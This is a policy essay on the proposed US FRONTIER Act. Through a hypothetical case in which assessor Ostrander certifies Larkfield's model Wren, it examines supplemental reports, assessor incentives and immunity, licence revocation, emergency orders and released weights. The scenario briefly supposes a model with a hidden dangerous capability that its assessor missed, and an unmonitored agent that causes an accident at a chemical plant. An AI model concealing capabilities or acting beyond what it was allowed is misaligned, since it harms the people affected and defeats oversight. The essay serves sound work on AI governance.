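| 14 | 24 September | Larkfield tells Ostrander what it has done or intends to do |
| 21 | 1 October | Ostrander gives Larkfield a signed opinion on whether that is adequate |
| 28 | 8 October | Larkfield sends its response and Ostrander's opinion to the Office |

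The supplemental report must describe the new information, recommend any further corrective action and assess whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If Ostrander determines that Wren poses such a risk, it must also refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, without waiting for the rest of the timetable.

The Office therefore knows about the problem by day 7, but may not know for another three weeks whether Larkfield is fixing it. The third of those weeks is hard to justify, because Ostrander has written its opinion by day 21 but sends it to Larkfield, which then has a week to pass it on. If Ostrander thinks Larkfield's plan is hopeless, the Office could be the last to find out, and would hear it from Larkfield. The bill could remove this delay by requiring Ostrander to send its opinion to Larkfield and the Office at the same time, as it does with the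 report.

Nothing happens to Wren during the 28 days because the section has no equivalent of suspension, and Larkfield can keep signing up customers. Larkfield can even satisfy the section by replying that it intends to do nothing, since the daily fine of up to $1 million applies only to failing to respond on time. The regulations on mandatory corrective action could change this. Fathom supports the bill but has similarly asked for more tools to push companies to close gaps early.

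It's also unclear how a favourable opinion on day 21 would affect the June finding. The bill refers to actions needed to "restore" acceptable mitigation, which suggests that Larkfield can regain its earlier status. But in June Ostrander approved actions that Larkfield had only promised, and it can do so again. A cautious customer should treat the finding as invalid until Ostrander has tested the repair.

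The section could have helped before the accident, because it also applies to statements in the developer's post-assessment report that are no longer accurate. Suppose Larkfield had promised in its 1 July report that monitoring would be working by mid-July. If Ostrander had asked about it on 20 July, learned that nobody had started and concluded that the promise was no longer accurate, Ostrander's own report would have been due on 27 July, before the agent reached the chemical plant. But Ostrander might not have asked, because the bill calls for "ongoing monitoring" by the assessor without defining it.

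### A superseded finding can stay on the website

Larkfield doesn't have to publish the supplemental report, and it could wait until 31 December to publish the next regular one. The public could therefore go on reading the June finding for 112 days after Ostrander decided it was no longer valid.

Some signs might become public earlier. If Larkfield responds by significantly changing its frontier AI framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days, though it doesn't have to mention the supplemental report. If it releases a substantially modified Wren, it must publish the results of its own assessment of catastrophic risk. State attorneys general who have opted in may receive supplemental reports, and one of them could warn the public, but the bill doesn't require anyone to send them the reports.

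Listed companies have a much shorter deadline. If an auditor tells an American company that investors should no longer rely on its earlier audit report, the company must announce this within four business days. In the same situation, the company would have to tell shareholders by 16 September.

Larkfield would probably object that an announcement would alert criminals to a weakness in Wren before anyone has repaired it. That is a good reason to keep the technique secret, but not to hide that the finding is no longer valid. One sentence would be enough: "Ostrander's finding of 1 June on Wren 3.2 has not been valid since 10 September." Attackers would learn only that somebody had found a weakness, which they may already assume about every model.

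The publication clause in section 5(j) covers only reports under subsection (f), so the fix would just be to add subsection (i). None of the changes to the bill that Lau and colleagues describe would do this, but Trahan's full text may go further when it appears.

### Would Ostrander report its own mistake?

When Ostrander withdraws a finding, it admits that something has gone wrong, possibly in its own work. Larkfield chose Ostrander and can choose another firm next time. The July text doesn't clearly prohibit Larkfield from changing firms during the 28 days, and if Larkfield did, we don't know which firm would have to sign the opinion on day 21.

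The bill tries to balance this by making an assessor's licence depend on how its clients' models turn out. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the assessor verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable mitigation. The assessor can save its licence by proving two things:

- it identified the failure in a regular or supplemental report and recommended an adequate remedy;
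- the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out that remedy, and not because of any deficiency in the assessor's own work.

This works reasonably well when a developer ignores good advice. In June Ostrander recommended closer monitoring, but Larkfield didn't do it. If the Office took action against Ostrander's licence, Ostrander could cite its report. The Office could reply that Ostrander had approved a plan without checking it, which might itself be a deficiency.

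The rule works badly when an assessor discovers its own mistake. Suppose Ostrander tells the Office on 17 September that it missed the hidden capability, and Larkfield follows its advice and repairs Wren in two weeks. Both have behaved well since September, but Wren "failed to achieve" acceptable mitigation from June onwards because of Ostrander's testing, not any disobedience by Larkfield. Read literally, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke Ostrander's licence, and the best evidence for revoking it is Ostrander's own report.

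Larkfield's prompt response doesn't help Ostrander, even when nobody made a mistake. If a new kind of attack makes Wren dangerous and Larkfield blocks it as soon as Ostrander reports it, the failure still didn't come from Larkfield ignoring a recommendation. The sponsors can't have wanted assessors to lose their licences for reporting a problem that the developer then fixed. A sensible official would look for a way round the wording, but an assessor deciding whether to report can't count on the official finding one.

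As a rough illustration, suppose only Ostrander knows about its mistake, its contract with Larkfield is worth $6 million, and its other licensed work is worth $40 million. If it reports the mistake, it loses Larkfield and has a 30% chance of losing its licence, for an expected loss of 6 + 0.3 × 40 = $18 million. If it stays silent and somebody else finds the mistake, it loses Larkfield and has a 90% chance of losing its licence, for an expected loss of $42 million. Staying silent therefore has a lower expected loss whenever the chance of discovery is below 18/42, or about 43%.

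| Rule | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| 30% risk to the licence after an honest report | 43% |
| 5% risk after an honest report | 19% |
| 30% risk, plus a $50 million fine for concealment | 20% |
| 5% risk, plus the fine | 9% |

I made up the figures, and the calculation assumes that Ostrander cares only about money and that no employee tells the Office. But protecting honest reporters works about as well here as a fine larger than the firm's value, and it does the public much less harm if the Office gets the facts wrong.

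Staying silent becomes riskier for Ostrander over time. It must not knowingly leave anything material out of a report, and its lead partner has to certify in the next regular report that it hasn't. From 1 December, it would therefore have to lie to keep the secret. However, the bill's fines apply to developers, and any penalty for an assessor that lies is left to the licensing rules.

### What the immunity covers

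The bill protects Ostrander from most lawsuits, which could otherwise give it another reason to report early. The bill's exception for wilful misconduct uses the definition in the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Roughly, a plaintiff has to prove that Ostrander acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no justification and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly probable. Proving recklessness isn't enough. An assessor that followed the bill, the regulations and the Under Secretary's recommendations can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. The plaintiff also can't demand Ostrander's files until Ostrander has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request.

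There is a serious argument for some kind of immunity. A catastrophe under this bill can mean more than $1 billion in damage. A testing firm with $50 million in insurance couldn't pay for that, and its insurer might refuse to cover it at all. Without protection, perhaps nobody competent would apply for a licence. Fathom answers the worry about accountability by saying that the government can revoke an assessor's licence if its work proves inadequate.

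But the immunity covers only losses from a catastrophic risk, which for injuries means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, so Ostrander can be better protected after a worse accident. Sixty people were hurt when the valve opened. If 51 of the injuries were serious, Ostrander would probably be immune from Calder's claim. If only 50 were, she could sue it under ordinary state law, though she would still have to show that it owed her a duty of care.

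The immunity also encourages silence. Suppose Ostrander withdraws its finding in September, customers leave, and in November the university discovers that it made a mistake. Larkfield might sue Ostrander for the lost sales. No catastrophe has happened, so on the natural reading the immunity doesn't apply. If Ostrander had instead kept quiet about a real danger and hundreds of people had died, it would have been immune unless somebody could prove wilful misconduct. Ostrander could defend itself against Larkfield by showing that the bill required it to report, and it could write some protection into its contract. Even so, its lawyers would see a greater legal risk in reporting a danger that wasn't real than in failing to report one that was.

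Aviation has a better model. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it to a system run by NASA within ten days, and the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licences. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could let an assessor keep its licence if it reported a mistake promptly, before anybody else exposed it, and if its original work had been honest and competent. The same law could protect good-faith withdrawals from developers' lawsuits and remove the immunity from an assessor that withheld evidence. Those changes would make early reporting the safest choice for Ostrander, which it isn't under the July text.

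### When the assessor loses its licence

Suppose the Office revokes Ostrander's licence in October. Ostrander has certified Larkfield and two other developers, and nobody has found anything wrong with the other two. Their customers will want to know whether those certificates still count.

Article 36 of the EU AI Act covers what happens to certificates when a notified body loses its designation. For example, if Ireland had designated a European branch of Ostrander as a notified body and revoked the designation on 1 March 2029, the branch would have ten days to tell a German company whose system it had certified. Ireland would have to assess how the decision affects the branch's certificates, make the branch suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued, and arrange for somebody to keep the branch's files.

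If the branch issued the company's certificate properly, the certificate remains valid for nine months, until 1 December 2029, on two conditions. The German authority must confirm that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Another notified body must take immediate responsibility for the system in writing and complete its own assessment within twelve months of the revocation.

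The new body has until 1 March 2030, but the old certificate expires three months earlier. The German authority can cover the gap by extending the certificate three months at a time, up to twelve months in total. It isn't entirely clear whether those twelve months include the first nine. These periods come from the Act as adopted in 2024. The EU has amended it since, so a company that depends on them should check the current version.

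If Ireland only suspends the branch's designation, the certificates can continue without the nine-month limit, provided Ireland confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets out a timetable for solving the branch's problems. Alternatively, Ireland can stop the branch from issuing new certificates and decide whether it is still fit to oversee existing ones. If it isn't, the German company has three months to find a temporary replacement. An assessor that closes voluntarily must give a year's notice if the closure is planned, and its certificates may last another nine months if another body takes them over.

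All this depends on another body having time for the work. In 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers of older medical devices several more years to get new certificates, partly because there were too few notified bodies to process them. The shortage could be worse for frontier models if only a handful of firms assess them. If three firms shared eight developers evenly and one lost its licence, the other two would each have 50% more work.

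California's SB 813 doesn't address the question. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the Government Operations Agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating an assessor's designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the assessor's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list doesn't include a wrong finding by itself, though a series of them would cast doubt on the assessor's competence. The law allows temporary suspension, which the FRONTIER Act's list of mandatory grounds doesn't mention.

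The section doesn't state what happens to audits that the auditor finished before losing its designation. This may matter less than it seems in a Californian lawsuit, because the clause that makes an audit relevant evidence depends on the standard the auditor followed, not on whether the auditor is still designated. Larkfield could still show the jury the audit, and Calder could try to show that the state had since terminated the auditor's designation, and why.

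The FRONTIER Act's provisions on licensing and assessment also don't address old findings. If Ostrander lost its licence, its June report on Larkfield would stay on the website, and no licensed firm would clearly be responsible for correcting it. Ostrander would keep its immunity for the report, because that depends on whether it had a licence when it did the assessment. Larkfield's problem would be more urgent, because it must retain a licensed assessor and the bill gives it no time to replace one that loses its licence. Each day without one could cost it up to $1 million. Larkfield would be relying on the US Attorney General, who doesn't have to sue, to give it time to find a replacement.

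American regulators have faced this situation before. In March 2002, after prosecutors indicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen over the Enron scandal, more than 2,000 listed companies faced losing their auditor during the reporting season. The Securities and Exchange Commission quickly wrote temporary rules. Companies that couldn't get an audit in time could file unaudited accounts by the usual deadline and audited ones within 60 days. The Commission didn't require every Andersen client to have its earlier accounts audited again, which would have overwhelmed the remaining audit firms.

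A frontier-model law should settle these questions in advance, and the answers should depend on why the assessor lost its licence. If Ostrander had sold favourable findings, the Office should suspend all its findings immediately. If a rival developer bought a stake in Ostrander in August, its June reports are probably sound, and only the later ones need checking. Obsolete methods, another ground for revocation in the FRONTIER Act, are harder to deal with because they cast doubt on every finding that relied on them, including those of firms that still have their licences.

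## Government orders against a certified model and the developer's appeal

Wren keeps running even if Ostrander withdraws its finding. Only Larkfield or the government can stop it, and the government may want to do so while the certificate is still in force.

Aviation regulators have long treated grounding an aircraft and revoking its certificate as separate acts. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order on 13 March 2019. The order prohibited American airlines from flying the MAX and everyone else from flying it in American airspace. The FAA did not revoke the type certificate, which is its approval of the design, so Boeing could repair the aircraft under its existing approval. The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020 and, on the same day, required airlines to install new flight-control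 software and make other changes before the aircraft returned to service.

After a DC-10 lost an engine and crashed in Chicago in 1979, the FAA suspended the model's type certificate. The suspension grounded American DC-10s, but the FAA needed a separate rule to keep foreign airlines' DC-10s out of American airspace.

Ostrander has to decide whether its June finding is still right, while an official who wants to stop Wren has to decide whether it is too dangerous to leave running next week. The official may be right to stop it before anyone knows whether Ostrander made a mistake. If the official had to get the certificate withdrawn first, the public would have to wait for a private firm to finish investigating itself. A withdrawal also doesn't always justify stopping a model, since an assessor may withdraw a certificate over something like a missed audit.

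Ostrander's finding and the government's order are separate acts, so while the order kept Wren offline, Larkfield could truthfully tell customers that the finding still stood. But it would mislead them if it didn't also mention the order.

### The test for an emergency order

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending".

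That definition is loose because a catastrophic risk is only a risk of harm, so a risk that exists today is "present" even if the harm is years away. Federal mining law has a clearer test, under which a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure somebody before the mine's operator can remove it. A court might read "imminent" in that ordinary sense, but writing the mining test into the bill would be safer.

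The Secretary's test also leaves out the model's benefits, which Ostrander's standard includes. Suppose Wren's benefits are worth $5 billion and its expected catastrophic harm is $3 billion. The Secretary could correctly find that the risk justifies an order even though Ostrander had correctly found that the benefits outweigh it.

The bill does not say whether a favourable finding has any effect on an order. Larkfield could still offer the finding as evidence, and it would help most if Ostrander had examined the danger that worried the Secretary. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of the problem. A final order that did not mention a licensed assessor's contrary finding would probably be hard to defend in court.

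An assessor can also start the process through its 72-hour referral, but the Secretary can act without a referral and doesn't have to act on one. An assessor must refer a model only if it fails the standard for acceptable mitigation, so Ostrander doesn't have to refer a model if it thinks the benefits still outweigh the danger, even when the danger is imminent.

Anthropic's best argument about Fable 5 is that other public models could find the same software flaws. This argument might be weaker under section 8, because the bill's exclusion for publicly available information applies only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic would have to rely on another clause, which counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available".

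### Forty-five days, then ninety

Suppose Ostrander refers Wren to the Secretary on 12 September. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The Secretary must first give Larkfield notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the danger leaves no time. In that case, the Secretary must give Larkfield the chance to fix the problem soon after issuing the order. The bill sets no minimum notice period.

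| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 September | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | 18 September | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | 25 September | Last day for Larkfield to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | 25 October | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if Larkfield applied on day 10 |
| 45 | 30 October | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |

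Larkfield gains by applying early, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the Secretary took the full thirty days, the order would lapse on day 38 if Larkfield applied on day 1, but would last until day 45 anyway if it applied on day 8 or later.

If the Secretary misses the deadline, the order lapses. Once Larkfield has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order without deciding the application, and can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. However, the bill doesn't require the decision to be in the government's favour. Read literally, it would let a Secretary who had lost the argument at the hearing issue a final order anyway, though a court would probably strike down that order.

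A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and it lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding on the current facts. If the Secretary issued a final order on 26 October, it would lapse on 24 January, after Wren had been restricted for 131 days. The 737 MAX order had no end date and lasted about twenty months. To keep a model off the market that long, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and six renewals.

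If the Secretary has published methods for judging these risks, a final order must include an assessment that uses them. But section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary can avoid the assessment by publishing none.

The Secretary can limit the order to certain users, purposes or channels, or allow Wren to be used only with a safeguard, rather than switch it off everywhere. After the accident at the chemical plant, a sensible order would have barred Larkfield's engineers from running Wren agents with internet access unless somebody was monitoring them, and the hospital chain's triage software would have kept working. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

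Customers might not hear about the order until Wren stopped answering, because the Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones.

### How Larkfield could fight the order

At the hearing, the Secretary must show Larkfield all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define this phrase. Federal contracting rules use it to mean evidence that supports a reasonable belief, which is a much lower standard than "more likely than not". If the Secretary applied that meaning here, Larkfield could lose even if its evidence were stronger.

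The Secretary also decides the outcome of the hearing, although a hearing officer may conduct it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary who licenses assessors but doesn't need that official's agreement. Nobody outside the department has to review the evidence at this stage.

Larkfield can also apply for the order to be lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action. The Secretary must lift the order once Larkfield meets those conditions or the imminent risk has gone. If Larkfield can fix Wren quickly, applying is likely to be faster than the hearing. If the application fails, the Secretary can summarily reject a later one that contains no new facts.

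Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on some constitutional claims. Larkfield can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, which the judge can do only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Larkfield might get to court sooner by skipping the hearing, because the Secretary could then issue a final order as early as day 11. But the Secretary could also wait until just before day 45, or let the provisional order lapse. If it lapsed, no court could rule on whether the evidence had justified it. Commerce lifted the Fable 5 controls after 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would never have reached a judge.

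A 45-day order can be expensive for a developer. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that companies recover a significant share of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. If that period is four months, a 45-day order would take up more than a third of it.

One reason to keep judges out at first is that a judge who misunderstood the technical evidence could suspend the order and let a catastrophe happen, whereas a mistaken order costs Larkfield money that it might earn back later. But six weeks is a long time for one politician to both make the accusation and rule on it. Congress could let a court suspend a provisional order if the Secretary couldn't produce any substantial evidence for it, which would stop the worst abuses and rarely block an order in a real emergency.

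The constitutional exception may not help much either. It covers claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. If the Secretary stopped Wren because Larkfield's chief executive had criticised the president, Larkfield would be complaining about a single act of retaliation, which doesn't clearly fit the exception's wording. A judge might read the exception broadly, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court required Congress to be very clear if it wants to bar constitutional claims from court altogether. The government would reply that the bill only postpones such a claim until the final order.

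### American licences and European recalls

Under 5 USC 558(c), the general American rule on taking away licences, an agency must give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Section 8 has the same structure but a narrower exception, since only a lack of time excuses the Secretary from giving notice.

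The general rule would protect Ostrander, whose licence comes from a federal agency. It probably wouldn't protect Larkfield, because the finding comes from Ostrander, a private firm, and Larkfield doesn't need government approval to release Wren.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than models. Under those definitions, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall aims to get back or disable what customers already have.

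The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk before it requests measures to reduce that risk. For a recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". This is the least specific test, even though a recall is the most drastic measure, but EU law also requires a recall to be proportionate. The developer has at least ten working days to respond first, unless the matter is urgent.

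The Commission can also talk to the developer before requesting anything and make the developer's promises legally binding. In June, Larkfield promised Ostrander that it would monitor its own engineers' agents. If it had made the same promise to the Commission, the Commission could have made it binding. The FRONTIER Act has no equally clear way to enforce such a promise.

### The legal basis of the Fable 5 order

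On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. But a letter covering every foreign national worldwide was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

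The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. The letter didn't explain what those uses were, or why the rule should apply to a Canadian lawyer. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Under the Act, several departments identify such technology together. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

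It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. People who use Fable 5 receive answers, but never the weights or the source code. Under Commerce's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. But Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing, since giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program isn't an export under the same rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

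Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion's case would have been difficult even if the controls had stayed in place, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from 5 USC 558(c) and from the usual court review of agency action. A challenger therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

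| | FRONTIER Act order | EU request under Article 93 | Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond beforehand | Unspecified; none if time forbids | At least ten working days, unless urgent | None in the letter procedure; 90 minutes to comply |
| Reasons | Preliminary basis at once, full finding in a final order | Exact grounds | Legal provisions, but no explanation of the danger |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None | None |
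| Court review | After a final order | Available at once | Only for excess of power or constitutional claims |

HSF Kramer suggests that cooperating with the government may get a company faster and better results than a lawsuit. That is reasonable advice to a client, but if every developer takes it, no court will decide whether Commerce has this power. A settlement can also require more concessions from a developer than a court victory would. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

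Members of Congress from both parties questioned the approach at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the department was making major policy in private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation didn't necessarily mean more national security.

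The June procedure's lack of reasons and deadlines is hard to justify by the need for speed, though speed is the best argument for a private letter. If officials believed that anyone could unlock the full hacking abilities of a model with hundreds of millions of users, they couldn't spend six months writing a rule. But a provisional order under section 8 would take effect as quickly as a letter, and the Secretary would still have to describe the danger, state how to get the order lifted and defend it within weeks.

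Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over such a restriction imposed any other way. Commerce might still be able to issue another order like the Fable 5 one by saying that it was acting on a different risk to national security. A court could reject that explanation if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason, but the developer would have to prove that it was, using documents that Commerce holds.

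### A testing framework that stays secret

Ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told officials to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners.

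The order disclaims mandatory licensing. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so Larkfield would have no claim under it if the government kept testing Wren for 60 days. The framework was due in early August, and the White House decided to keep it secret, according to De Mooy.

Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. After the Fable 5 shutdown, developers understood what he meant. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners approved by the administration, at the government's request. Because the government had not issued an order, OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. Section 8 would make an improper restriction unenforceable, but that would not help with requests, which are already unenforceable and which companies follow because they fear what the government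 will do if they refuse.

Hyperdimensional calls the result a licensing system in which nobody, including the officials who run it, knows the requirements. The essay's author, a former White House adviser, still thinks the administration is right to worry about catastrophic risk. De Mooy also accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She wants the government to publish which abilities trigger a review and how long it can last, give written reasons, allow an appeal to another authority, and let the developer release the model if the review exceeds its time limit.

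The administration has some good reasons for secrecy. A published test could show hostile governments which attacks American officials fear most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Early access also gives trusted companies time to repair their systems before attackers can use the model. These reasons justify classifying the tests, but not keeping the deadline secret or denying developers an explanation. De Mooy notes that the government has for decades published the encryption strength that requires an export licence while keeping its assessment methods classified.

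A month before the president signed the executive order, Emma Hatheway raised a different objection in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). She argued that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that companies shouldn't help design the review of their own models. The Fable 5 order soon showed that there could be consequences, but it didn't address her concern about independence. The executive order still has officials design the framework with developers.

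A private certificate has no stated role in this process. If Larkfield brought Ostrander's finding to the National Security Agency, officials could read it, ignore it or ask for the test data, and Larkfield might never learn what they did with it.

### Copies, descendants and released weights

The FRONTIER Act extends an order to any model made by modifying the named model's weights, including by compressing the model or merging it with another, unless the order provides otherwise. Without this rule, Larkfield could evade an order against Wren 3.2 by fine-tuning the model for a day and calling it Wren 3.3.

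The order also covers models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, but only if they are developed after the Secretary serves it. Suppose Larkfield finished a small model, Wren Mini, in July by training it on Wren 3.2's answers. Wren Mini might have learned the same dangerous capability, but an order served in September wouldn't automatically cover it. The Secretary would have to name Wren Mini, and might not know it existed.

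An order binds Larkfield, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. An outsider who modifies Wren independently isn't bound, even though the order covers the modified model.

That matters most if Larkfield has released Wren's weights. While Wren runs only on Larkfield's servers, Larkfield can switch it off for everyone, but once the weights are out, anyone with suitable computers can run Wren without contacting Larkfield and can train away its refusals. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Somebody posted them online about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

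If 20,000 people had downloaded Wren and 99% of them deleted it when asked, 200 copies would remain, and each owner could make more. Many of those owners would probably live outside the United States. A European recall would have the same problem, because neither the Commission nor Larkfield could find the copies or disable them.

An order can stop the spread of a model's weights only before the developer releases them. If Larkfield had already released the weights, an order would shut down its own service, where the safeguards still worked, and leave the unprotected copies running. Releasing weights counts as a substantial modification, so Larkfield would have to publish its risk assessment, but it could wait until the day of release, too late for the Secretary to read it and act. The bill should require Larkfield to send the assessment to the Secretary some weeks before release.
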